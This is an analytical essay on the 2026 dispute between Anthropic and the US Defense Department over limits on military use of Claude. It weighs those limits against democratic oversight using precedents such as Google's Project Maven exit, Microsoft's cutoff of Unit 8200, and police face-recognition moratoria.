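Premise 3 is weaker. Someone with a veto can stop a decision, whereas Anthropic couldn't see how the Department used Claude, let alone stop it. "Veto" better describes the real-time calls for exceptions that Michael said the company had proposed, because they would have given an executive a say in a live operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any other role in operational decisions. A flat ban gives a supplier less power over particular operations than a ban with exceptions, because nobody has to ask the supplier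 for permission.

How much a supplier's refusal restrains the state also depends on the alternatives. In February 2026 Claude was the only language model on the Department's classified networks, so for a short time a ban on using Claude for a task was close to a ban on using any language model for it. Thayer's complaint about embedded vendors is most persuasive in this situation, and it lost much of its force once OpenAI and others arrived. The Department also knew about the limits when it embedded Claude, since they were in Anthropic's terms from the beginning.

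The government's position was also in tension with itself. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's restrictions were unnecessary because military policy or legislation already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. If the restrictions only repeated existing rules, they took no decision away from anyone. The Pentagon could reply that a company might interpret "mass surveillance" more broadly than a court would. That concern is reasonable, but if the restrictions could forbid things the law allows, they weren't redundant.

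Anthropic told the court that it had no technical means of enforcing its limits, yet it described them as essential to its founding purpose. The two statements are compatible only if the company expected officials to keep a promise that it couldn't check.

### What a seller may refuse and what it knows

Both sides accept that a company may turn down government business. If a developer may refuse to sell, it is hard to see why it may not offer a narrower product and let the buyer decide. Judge Henderson's dissent defended a seller's freedom to do this openly. In a passage that CCIA quoted, she argued that under the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Department considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Anthropic's replacement would then have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

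Henderson was interpreting a statute. At the hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her argument protects a company that offers restricted terms, but it does not oblige the state to accept them.

Another reply is that a developer knows things about its model that the buyer doesn't. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and were not an attempt to second-guess the Department's expertise. Similarly, nobody accuses a manufacturer of claiming a veto over construction when it rates a crane for ten tonnes. This reply supports Amodei's doubts about lethal autonomous warfare well, but it justifies a limit only while the model's faults remain. If independent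 tests showed that a later model made fewer fatal mistakes than soldiers do, a company that relied on this argument would have to drop its objection or find other grounds for it.

Expertise is less relevant to surveillance. Anthropic had a technical worry, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But its main concern was the gap in existing law, and engineers have no special authority on what the law should allow. Anthropic also said that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", which is a good reason for it to decline a contract but not a reason for anyone else to follow its rules.

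### Lawful is not the same as overseen

The democratic objection is strongest as a defence of elected authority in general. In the 2026 dispute, the president and his appointees exercised that authority. The US Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, but it also gives Congress power to make rules for the armed forces, and the courts decide whether officials have broken the law. A company's limit may therefore interfere with the executive's choices without overriding anything Congress has decided.

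A use of AI is lawful if no rule forbids it. It is overseen if someone outside the office that chose it can find out about it, judge it and have it stopped. Many lawful activities, such as judge-approved wiretaps, are well overseen. Others are lawful only because nobody has written a rule about them, and outsiders may never learn that they happened. An "any lawful use" clause guarantees at most that the Department will follow its own understanding of the law.

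Congress tried to build some oversight into the supply chain statutes. Under section 3252, the Secretary has to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they wouldn't work. According to Lin, Hegseth sent six identical notices with no such discussion. She also asked the government's lawyer whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no. These incidents concern the punishment of a supplier rather than the use of AI, but they are reasons not to assume that the executive's decisions will reach Congress in a form it can check.

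Defenders of the Department can point out that two courts ruled on the designations within seven months, and that one ruled against the government. That is real oversight, but it happened because a wealthy company knew about the decision and could afford to sue. A citizen whose data an intelligence agency has analysed usually doesn't know it, and the two lawsuits won't reveal what the Department does with its AI because they were about excluding a supplier.

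Premise 4, that a supplier's limit adds nothing to public oversight, is true of a clause that stays secret. But Anthropic's limits became public, and the litigation over them produced sworn statements about how the Department tests models and what a supplier can see. Legislators can use that information whether or not they agree with Anthropic. It came more from the open dispute than from the clauses, and legislators would have learned much less if a developer had quietly accepted the same limits.

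### A test case: purchased data about citizens

The hardest case for both sides is analysing data that the government has lawfully bought. By Amodei's account, this was also the last obstacle to a deal. Suppose a defence intelligence unit buys a year of location records, without names, for one million phones in the United States. The unit asks a model to work out where each owner sleeps, works and worships, and to list anyone who may be meeting foreign agents.

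In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to get a long history of a phone's location from the phone company. The Court did not decide whether an agency may buy similar records from a commercial seller. The Department's internal rules may restrict how the unit uses such records, but the executive branch writes those rules and can change them.

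In a hypothetical case, a human analyst needs four hours to reconstruct one phone owner's habits, so a million phones would take 4 million hours, or about 2,000 analysts working for a year. The unit would probably never attempt it. If an AI model needs one minute per phone, 1,000 copies running at once would finish in about 17 hours. The purchase is as lawful as before, but the labour required no longer protects anyone's privacy. This is the most concrete form of Anthropic's claim that the law has fallen behind.

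The search would also make mistakes. Suppose 100 of the million owners are meeting foreign agents, and the model flags 99 of them but also 1% of everyone else. The list will contain about 10,100 people, of whom roughly 10,000 are innocent. A lawyer could approve the search without learning this. The developer might know enough about the model to warn the unit, although a competent government tester could also discover the problem.

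Supporters of democratic authority would say that officials must weigh these errors against the danger of missing a spy. If the unit misses one, the public will blame the government, not the company that supplied the model. Congress can prohibit the search if voters dislike it. This is a good answer as long as Congress and the voters know about the search. If the government treats the purchase as needing no warrant, no judge will review it in advance, and the million phone owners will have no reason to suspect anything. The congressional committees that oversee intelligence may find out, but they depend heavily on what the agencies tell them.

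Anthropic's clause would have given the unit's lawyers a reason to object and a worried analyst something to cite. It would not have let Anthropic see the search, and the unit could now run the same search on a model from a supplier with looser terms. The clause also leaves Anthropic's unelected executives to decide how many phones a search can cover before it counts as mass surveillance. A million phones sounds like mass surveillance, but 500 phones near the site of a bombing may not.

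A statute could settle that question for every supplier at once. Until Congress passes one, removing the clause leaves the decision with the unit's superiors and their lawyers, not with Congress or a court. They may decide well, but they are also the people whose conduct needs overseeing. The public loses little when the clause disappears if an inspector general or a congressional committee can examine the search. Without that review, removing the clause takes away one of the few reasons anyone involved had to consider whether the search should go ahead.

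## What followed earlier refusals of defence work

The Department's break with Anthropic is less than a year old, too recent to show how military practice will change without the company's limits. The effects of earlier refusals of defence and police work have had more time to appear. For each, it helps to ask whether the buyer continued the work, who took over and how soon, whether the replacement worked under fewer limits, and whether the refusal changed policy anyway.

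### Google and Project Maven

In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, approved Project Maven, a plan to use AI to search drone video for people, vehicles and other objects. Special operations troops in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the project. They later found some uses for it, and during one raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

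Google joined in September 2017 through a Virginia contractor called ECS Federal (The Intercept, 2018). It told its employees that this was "only" a $9 million project, but leaked documents showed that executives hoped for $250 million a year (The Intercept, 2019). In public, Google said the software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only" (quoted in CRN's *Reports*). Defence officials stressed that the AI would reduce analysts' workload, but they were franker than Google in acknowledging that the military's work sometimes means finding and killing people, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* (2019).

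After the contract became public in March 2018, employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel it and swear off "warfare technology". They also argued that the work could "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent", as quoted in Discover's *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract*. More than 3,000 people had signed the letter by early April, and the total reached about 4,000. Some employees resigned, though nobody seems to have an exact count. AI News (2019) reported "at least a dozen" resignations, while Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of dozens.

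On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told employees that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. A week later Google published its AI principles. Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

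The protest very probably caused the decision. Greene told the meeting that Google wouldn't take on Maven again because the backlash had been so damaging, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Google played this down in its official explanations. In a blog post about the principles, it wrote that it had seen the need for them when it first considered the contract. Its senior vice president for global affairs, Kent Walker, later described leaving Maven as pressing "the reset button" on one "discrete contract", according to FedScoop's *Google's departure from Project Maven*. Both statements may be true, but Google had no such principles when it signed the contract and published them only after thousands of employees objected.

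### Who kept Maven going

Contract records show that ECS Federal, the company Google had worked through on Project Maven, stayed on after Google withdrew. Between September 2018 and February 2020 the project issued three contracts to ECS Federal, one to a firm called MORSE and a cooperative agreement to Carnegie Mellon University, according to Tech Inquiry's *DNL DataFusion*. These records complicate the usual account that Palantir took over from Google. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Palantir as stepping in shortly after Google withdrew.

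Jack Poulson traced at least $50 million in payments to Amazon and Microsoft for Maven work, and therefore doubted that Palantir and another defence company, Anduril, had "taken over" (Poulson, 2023, *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*). Palantir's work also differed from Google's. Google's software recognised objects in images, while Palantir had been working since 2018 on the display platform that became the Maven Smart System.

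Google's software outlasted its contract, and another company maintained the algorithms after March 2019. Walker told employees that Google's ethics reviewers had approved the new vendor, which would run some of the work on ordinary Google cloud servers. Apple bought the vendor in early 2020 and stopped its Maven work, as Kraus recounts, but Maven continued.

The Department had nine months' notice of Google's exit and several other suppliers already at work, so replacing Google was easier than replacing Claude on the classified networks in 2026. It is less clear whether the replacements were less constrained, because Google's main restraint was a set of principles that it wrote after deciding to leave, and nobody has published limits in its Maven contract comparable to Anthropic's. But the project moved closer to the use of force. In 2020 an army corps began testing Palantir's platform for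 targeting. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the same corps used it to pass Ukrainian forces as many as 267 possible targets in a day. One officer described approving the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession.

Google's principles would probably have ruled out that work, but Google could have enforced them only by leaving then rather than earlier. Its employees might have raised the alarm sooner if they had still been involved, though the alarm they raised in 2018 did not stop the Department from expanding the project.

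Supporters of Maven thought the refusal did harm. The Washington Times (2018) reported that Work, who had left the Pentagon by then, asked what Google's employees would say if the project saved 500 American lives. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, a member of the Maven team wrote that they would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. AI that finds civilians reliably could save lives. But the team member didn't establish that the protest caused a significant delay or that the software would have recognised those civilians in time, and the claim about Kabul depends on both. Google supported the project until March 2019, and its algorithms remained in use afterwards.

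### The Pentagon's own principles

In 2018, after the Google protest, Defence Secretary Jim Mattis asked the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers, for ethical principles on AI. Klare (2019) wrote in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* that the Department's leaders needed Silicon Valley's expertise and feared more such resistance. The board delivered its recommendations on 31 October 2019 after 15 months of work, so it must have started around the end of July 2018, two months after Google's announcement.

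There were other pressures that summer. The board's executive director, Josh Marcuse, told Defense One that the demand came from inside the Department, in particular from its chief information officer, Dana Deasy. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* cited the Department's AI strategy and a defence act that required a senior official to help develop ethical policies for AI. The protest probably hastened the principles and gave officials a reason to publish them, but the Department might well have written something similar without it.

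In February 2020 the Department adopted five principles, committing itself to AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Until then, its main rule on AI was the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, which did not cover software that helps people make decisions. Two of the board's recommendations come close to defining state oversight capacity. "Traceable" means that the Department's technical experts should understand how its systems work and where their data comes from, and "reliable" means that the Department should test each system throughout its life, for a clearly defined use.

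The principles were much weaker as limits on conduct. Like the directive, they call only for "appropriate" human judgement. Fortune (2020) reported that the anthropologist Lucy Suchman worried the exercise was partly "ethics-washing". Officials would also decide in private how to apply the principles.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had led Maven, said its biggest lesson was the need for transparency. Yet soon after the controversy the Department began exempting the project from journalists' freedom of information requests, and its budget is classified. Whether or not the protest prompted that secrecy, outsiders found it harder to oversee Maven while the Department was promising openness about AI in general.

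Google kept its voice, in Hirschman's sense, after leaving Maven. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Adopts New Ethical Principles For Artificial Intelligence* reports that Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google's parent company, led the board that wrote the principles, and that its members included executives from Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Google could quit one contract and still help to shape policy because it remained a company the Department wanted to work with. Anthropic lost that standing when the Department declared it a supply chain risk.

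### Google's return

Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, after six years and eight months. Someone familiar with the decision told Defense One (2025) that the change corrected an "overcorrection". Google argued that democracies should lead in AI as international competition grows.

Google signed its classified agreement with the Department in April 2026, and employees protested again. Close to 600 signed an open letter, and the total later reached around 1,000. This time the company told them it "proudly" worked with the military. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, found that employees had lost much of the leverage they had in 2018. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven (and who shares the reporter's surname), blamed layoffs and tighter control of internal communication, since Google had shut down many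 mailing lists and its internal social network. Google could also point out that its competitors had signed similar terms, and that refusing them carried legal and business risks.

Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who had criticised the agreement in public, first tried to stop it from inside. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how he lobbied Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, messaged the chief executive, and proposed a framework that was never evaluated. A Google director resigned over the defence contracts in June (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, left over the company's military contracts with the United States and Israel (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). None of these departures has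 changed the agreement. The 2018 protest succeeded because managers were worried about losing employees, but by 2026 they were more worried about losing the Department as a customer.

### Microsoft and Amazon stay

Amazon and Microsoft employees also protested in 2018, but neither company withdrew. In June Amazon employees asked Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, to stop selling face recognition to the police and to stop hosting Palantir, which supplied the immigration authorities. In October a group of Microsoft employees published an anonymous letter urging the company not to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google had just dropped out of the bidding, partly on ethical grounds. A few months later, Microsoft workers demanded that the company cancel a contract to adapt its headsets for soldiers.

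Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, answered the JEDI letter by arguing that a company that left the defence market would have less opportunity to influence the debate about using technology responsibly. He added that employees with objections could ask to work on something else. Bezos argued that the country would be in trouble if its big technology companies turned their backs on the Department.

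There is little public evidence that staying gave Microsoft or Amazon more influence over military AI than Google had after leaving Maven. A Microsoft executive sat on the board that wrote the Pentagon's principles, but so did people from Google. Microsoft and Amazon both signed the classified agreements of May 2026, with no known limits beyond the law. They may have influenced smaller decisions in private, but there is no public sign that eight years of access gave them the power to set terms. They also may not have wanted to set them.

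### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

Microsoft eventually cut off a military customer. In May 2025, after an internal review, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence to date that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. In August, the Guardian and +972 Magazine reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had been storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud since 2022. The unit reportedly turned to Microsoft because its own servers couldn't hold an entire population's calls.

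Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It opened another review, and on 25 September it disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that the reviewers had examined only Microsoft's own business records, not the customer's data, and thanked the Guardian for reporting based on sources the company couldn't reach. Microsoft couldn't monitor compliance with this limit, and enforced it only after about three years of surveillance and a leak to journalists.

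The unit appears to have already moved the archive out of the Netherlands, within days of the first article, according to Guardian reporting excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to use Amazon Web Services, but neither Amazon nor the Israeli military confirmed this. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* put the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes.

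Berger (2025) reports in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* that Israeli officials said they had backed up the data and that the military's capabilities were undamaged. The officials had an obvious reason to play down the loss. Israel Hayom (2025) reported that the unit had lost AI analysis tools as well as storage, and that moving to another provider would take time. Rebuilding the software that searches recordings takes longer than copying them to a new server.

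If the archive did go to Amazon, Amazon may have had less power to object than Microsoft did. Google and Amazon share a $1.2 billion contract with the Israeli government, Project Nimbus. Leaked documents show that it forbids both companies from cutting off Israel's access even when Israel breaks their terms of service, according to *‘No restrictions’ and a secret ‘wink’*, a +972 report reprinted by Pearls and Irritations. Of all these cases, this one comes closest to the feared outcome in which a supplier that enforces its limits loses work to one that can't. But Israel negotiated the Nimbus terms before Microsoft acted, so Microsoft's exit did not create them. It is also not publicly known whether the contract would cover the phone calls.

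Microsoft finished its inquiry in June 2026 and promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts and better ways for employees to report concerns anonymously (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*). The investigators never examined the contents of the military data, The Decoder noted. The new rules apply to Microsoft and do not change Israeli surveillance policy.

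Berger argued that courts tend to defer to governments on national security and that internal watchdogs are unreliable, so technology companies may be among the few effective checks. He also warned that security agencies may stop relying on private companies if those companies keep cutting them off. An agency that built its own cloud would have no outside supplier to enforce terms, and fewer outsiders who could leak information.

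### Face recognition and the police

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies said within days of one another that they were ending or limiting sales of face recognition. IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition. Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of its Rekognition software, which it later extended indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until Congress passed a law governing it.

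Police forces had little need to find new suppliers, because specialist companies such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI already dominated the business. Microsoft said it had no such police customers. Clearview had built its database by collecting billions of photographs from the internet without asking the people in them, which the larger companies had avoided doing. Its chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that US police had used it for nearly a million searches. That is the company's own figure, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, also found heavy use. It reported the same year that federal law enforcement agencies had run about 60,000 searches on commercial face recognition services before requiring any training for the staff who used them.

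At least one major supplier, Clearview, was therefore less cautious than the companies that withdrew. The withdrawals can't explain its success, since hundreds of police forces were using it before June 2020. Congress still has not passed the law that Microsoft asked for. Some cities and states restricted police use of the technology, but San Francisco had banned it a year before the companies acted. The 2020 protests also pushed legislators and companies in the same direction.

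### MIT's weapons laboratory and the missile-defence pledge

Universities had faced the same choice decades earlier. The Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and submarine-launched nuclear missiles. On 4 March 1969 students and academics stopped research for a day to debate the military use of science, and in November demonstrators picketed the laboratory. A panel appointed by MIT's president, Howard Johnson, recommended keeping the laboratory and gradually shifting its work towards civilian problems. In 1970 Johnson decided to separate it from the university instead, and in 1973 it became the independent Charles Stark Draper Laboratory.

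After the laboratory left MIT, the same engineers went on doing much the same work for the armed forces. Donald MacKenzie's history of missile guidance, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), traces the laboratory's work from earlier submarine missiles to Trident, whose guidance it designed after the separation. Stuart Leslie's *The Cold War and American Science* (1993) also gives little reason to think that leaving MIT turned the laboratory away from weapons. MIT kept its other large defence laboratory, Lincoln.

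MIT lost its influence over the Draper Laboratory's projects. After the protests, a university committee had begun reviewing the laboratories' work, but its authority over Draper ended with the separation. The linguist Noam Chomsky, a member of Johnson's panel, had foreseen this problem. He opposed the research but wanted it to stay on campus, where people could see it and argue about it. It isn't clear how much the university gave up, because the committee was new and had never forced the laboratory to abandon a major weapons programme. Still, this is the clearest case in which critics got their institution to give up work they objected to and could then no longer see it.

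In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a pledge not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. Thousands of scientists signed, including more than half of the professors in the 20 leading US physics departments. The programme continued because weapons laboratories and defence companies did most of the work and other university researchers still applied for grants.

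Refusing money from the Strategic Defense Initiative did not stop scientists from judging it. David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from one of its advisory panels in 1985 and published his reasons. He argued that nobody could test the necessary software under realistic conditions before a nuclear war, so nobody could rely on it. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society, which had access to classified information, concluded that it would take at least another decade of research to learn whether laser and particle-beam weapons could defend against missiles.

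Congress repeatedly gave the programme less than Reagan requested. The scientists' doubts probably contributed, though so did budget deficits and disputes over arms control treaties. Unlike MIT's critics, the physicists could still learn about the work, because the government had let the Society's panel see classified research.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Did the buyer go on? | Who took over, and how soon? | Was the replacement less constrained? | Did policy change? |
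|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Maven, 2018 | Yes | Existing contractors and other firms, with no known gap | Probably, as the project moved into targeting | Google's principles, later weakened. The Pentagon's principles, partly because of the protest |
| Microsoft and Amazon protests, 2018–19 | Yes | Nobody, because the companies stayed | Does not apply | No clear effect |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Apparently, perhaps with weaker tools | Reportedly Amazon. The data moved within days | Possibly, if the Nimbus terms applied | Stricter checks at Microsoft, no known change in Israel |
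| Face recognition for police, 2020 | Yes | Specialist firms that were already selling it | Yes, in Clearview's case | No federal law. Local limits with several causes |
| MIT's laboratory, 1969–73 | Yes | The same laboratory, now independent | Yes, since MIT could no longer review its work | Little change in weapons work |
| Missile-defence pledge, 1985–86 | Yes, on smaller budgets than requested | Weapons laboratories, companies and other academics | Unclear | Perhaps some effect on funding |

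The first column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the table has only six cases and they were included for being famous. Agencies don't make the news when they quietly drop a project after their preferred supplier declines, or when they quietly find another supplier, so the table can't be used to estimate how often buyers carry on. There is also no control group, such as a project like Maven that Google's employees never protested against, so even the policy changes that followed a refusal might have happened without it.

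## Effects on the government's AI expertise

Premise 4 is that the departing supplier's people and knowledge helped the state to judge AI, and that the state loses them when the supplier leaves. Records of who took over a contract show little about how well officials understood the technology afterwards.

A government can gain AI expertise from a developer in three ways. The developer's engineers can advise an agency that uses its models, its researchers can leave for government jobs, and officials can learn how a model behaves by working with it every day. Ending a contract cuts off most of the advice and the daily practice with that developer's models. Researchers can still leave for government jobs, although the government may refuse to hire them.

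### Engineers who explain their own models

Anthropic sold the Department help with using AI as well as access to its models. Under the July 2025 agreement, it was to "integrate and optimize" AI across the Department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and its facility clearance let it support classified projects. Officials could learn about the models' weaknesses this way. For example, Amodei's January email to Michael explained the proposed limits by describing how Claude tends to fail. An engineer who has watched a model through months of training may know that it becomes overconfident when two sources conflict, and can tell an agency to test for that.

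Much of this advice loses its value once the agency stops using the model. The Department no longer needs to know Claude's quirks to run ChatGPT safely, and OpenAI promised to send its own cleared engineers. The more lasting loss is that officials now have one fewer leading developer to consult when they check another company's claims about what AI can do.

Agencies can still ask Anthropic for advice, up to a point. In August Judge Lin noted that the government was discussing collaboration on Mythos in "an array of sensitive contexts". But agencies can't count on this advice, because it depends on goodwill and can stop when negotiators fall out, whoever is at fault. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) blamed personality clashes for a breakdown between Anthropic and the White House that took the company's models offline in June. A White House official said the episode had nothing to do with the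 Pentagon fight, and a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

### The Burns case

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its unit for testing advanced models, but the appointment ended almost immediately. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that officials had asked Burns to resign, and that the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

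A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. A spokesman announced that Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, would be the new director. Neither statement addressed the Post's explanation. Accounts differ on whether Burns ever held the post. MeriTalk counts him as a director who resigned, while Mitchell wrote that he was still going through onboarding and corrected an earlier version of the story that described him as leaving CAISI.

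If the Post is right, the government extended its dispute with Anthropic to Burns, who had already left the company and was willing to work for the government. The loss of expertise therefore didn't result from a supplier leaving. Few people have done research at two leading AI developers, and even fewer are willing to work for a government salary. Others who have worked at Anthropic may now decide not to apply.

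A more charitable explanation is conflict of interest. US ethics rules generally keep new officials out of matters involving a recent employer for a year, and it would have been awkward to have a CAISI director who could not work on matters involving Anthropic. But the same difficulty arises with anyone hired straight from a leading developer, and Commerce presumably knew his background when it chose him. Fall himself left after three months, and in November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent leader.

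### Engineers on loan from other companies

The government also borrows people from industry. In December 2025 the federal personnel agency, OPM, launched the US Tech Force, which recruits technologists for federal departments and has them work with managers from private companies. OPM named 29 partner companies, including OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft and Palantir, but not Anthropic. In June 2026 it added nine more, including Scale AI and Cognition AI but again not Anthropic, according to ClearanceJobs' *OPM Recruits Scale AI and Eight Tech Firms* (2026). The new partners agreed to provide training and to nominate employees for temporary government service.

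Anthropic was absent from the first list, which came out more than two months before the ban, so the break probably does not explain its absence. OPM gave no reason for the omission. Anthropic may have declined, or OPM may never have asked.

The Army Reserve has a much smaller scheme for industry leaders. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201. The four, none of them from Anthropic, were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI.

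The break took little away from either scheme because Anthropic wasn't taking part. It may matter more if the schemes grow, since the engineers who arrive will know the products of companies that accepted the government's terms. For now the Tech Force is modest. It aimed to hire 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, but almost a month after the launch it hadn't hired its first cohort, according to NOTUS's *Silicon Valley Has Bought Into Trump’s ‘Tech Force’*. Palantir had by then committed to taking part in events and considering former recruits for jobs.

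### Learning by using the models

Far more officials learn about AI by using it than by talking to engineers. About 1.3 million defence employees have used the Department's AI tools through GenAI.mil, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). Claude was never available there, so these employees gained their experience on rival models. The ban ended practice with Claude elsewhere in the government, but officials plainly still get practice with other language models.

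Everyday use teaches people how to phrase a request and which mistakes to expect, but not how often a model is wrong, because users rarely check every answer. Losing access to one model therefore does the most damage to the work of officials whose job is to judge models. A Treasury official who advises on the risks of banks using Claude would want to try it on a bank's typical tasks, but the Treasury has cut off access. The official could pay for an account at home, but couldn't put confidential material into it.

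The National Security Agency kept using Mythos, and some of its staff probably know more about that model's hacking abilities than anyone else in government. But what they learn on classified networks won't easily reach the Treasury, let alone Congress.

### What AI professionals think of defence work

The government could make up for lost advisers by hiring its own experts, if enough of them want the work. In the spring of 2020, two years after the Google protest, the Georgetown research centre CSET emailed a survey to about 4,000 AI professionals in six US cities. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports 160 replies, a response rate of 4%. (CSET's later summary, *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, gives 164 replies and a rate of 1.4%.) Of those who answered, 38% felt positive about working on AI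 projects funded by the Department of Defense, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative.

Willingness depended heavily on the work. Aiken and colleagues showed each respondent one of five invented contracts. 86% were willing to work on a project to predict extreme weather for US disaster relief, compared with 42% for one to make US soldiers more effective in battle with augmented reality headsets. Only 21 people saw the first contract and 19 the second, so even with a random sample the true figures could be about 65% to 95% for the first and 23% to 64% for the second. The direction of the difference is still believable, because the difference between humanitarian and battlefield work remained when the researchers pooled the US and international versions.

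The drawback respondents chose most often was discomfort with how the Department might use their work. About 40% said that stronger commitments on safety, or on privacy and bias, would make them more willing to work with it. Two thirds knew nothing about the Pentagon's new ethical principles, and over half said the principles made no difference to their willingness. If commitments matter to recruits, Hegseth's memorandum against "Utopian Idealism" may have deterred some of them, regardless of what happened to Anthropic.

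RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, ran a larger survey between December 2020 and April 2021. It received 1,178 replies from software engineers, a response rate of 1.1%. CSET reported that 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. ExecutiveGov (2022) reported that at least a third at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses. But RAND asked how comfortable people felt, and someone can dislike a use of AI without turning down a job over it.

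A newer survey suggests that many people don't turn down jobs over such things. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States who were looking for work. Of these, 48% had no concern about military use of their labour and 30% were concerned or strongly concerned. On average, respondents ranked pay first and ethical concerns last among the listed job factors. When respondents who had applied to a company involved in something that troubled them were shown examples of its conduct, only 55% said they were less likely to apply. Many argued that the company would just hire someone else, which is the excuse Glover examined in 1975.

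With response rates this low, a few people with strong feelings could shift the results considerably. The student survey has no response rate because it recruited partly through online forums, and two thirds of its main group were Canadian. None of the three surveys compared attitudes before and after the break with Anthropic. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) found little research beyond individual cases on whether ethical worries keep AI companies away from defence work. Still, the surveys are evidence against the idea that AI professionals as a group refuse defence work. They fit better with a labour market in which the Department can fill most posts but struggles to fill some of the most sensitive ones.

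### Letters, a court brief and a resignation

By 1 March 2026, more than 450 Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter about the dispute, "We Will Not Be Divided", supporting Anthropic's limits, according to The Daily Perspective's *Tech Workers Draw a Line* (2026).

Eight days later a smaller group filed a court brief for Anthropic. It had 38 signatories, or 37 by the count in Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. The best known was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Irpan (2026) emphasised in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* that all of them signed in a personal capacity. According to Briefly's *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*, they argued that the blacklisting would chill professional debate about AI's risks and damage American competitiveness. The warning about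 debate matters more for the government's expertise, because officials learn a good deal for free from what researchers publish and argue about, including researchers who would never work for them.

OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned in protest at the Pentagon deal. She said domestic surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got" (Fortune, 2026). At Google, the April agreement led to several departures, including Turner's, and a letter with around 1,000 signatures.

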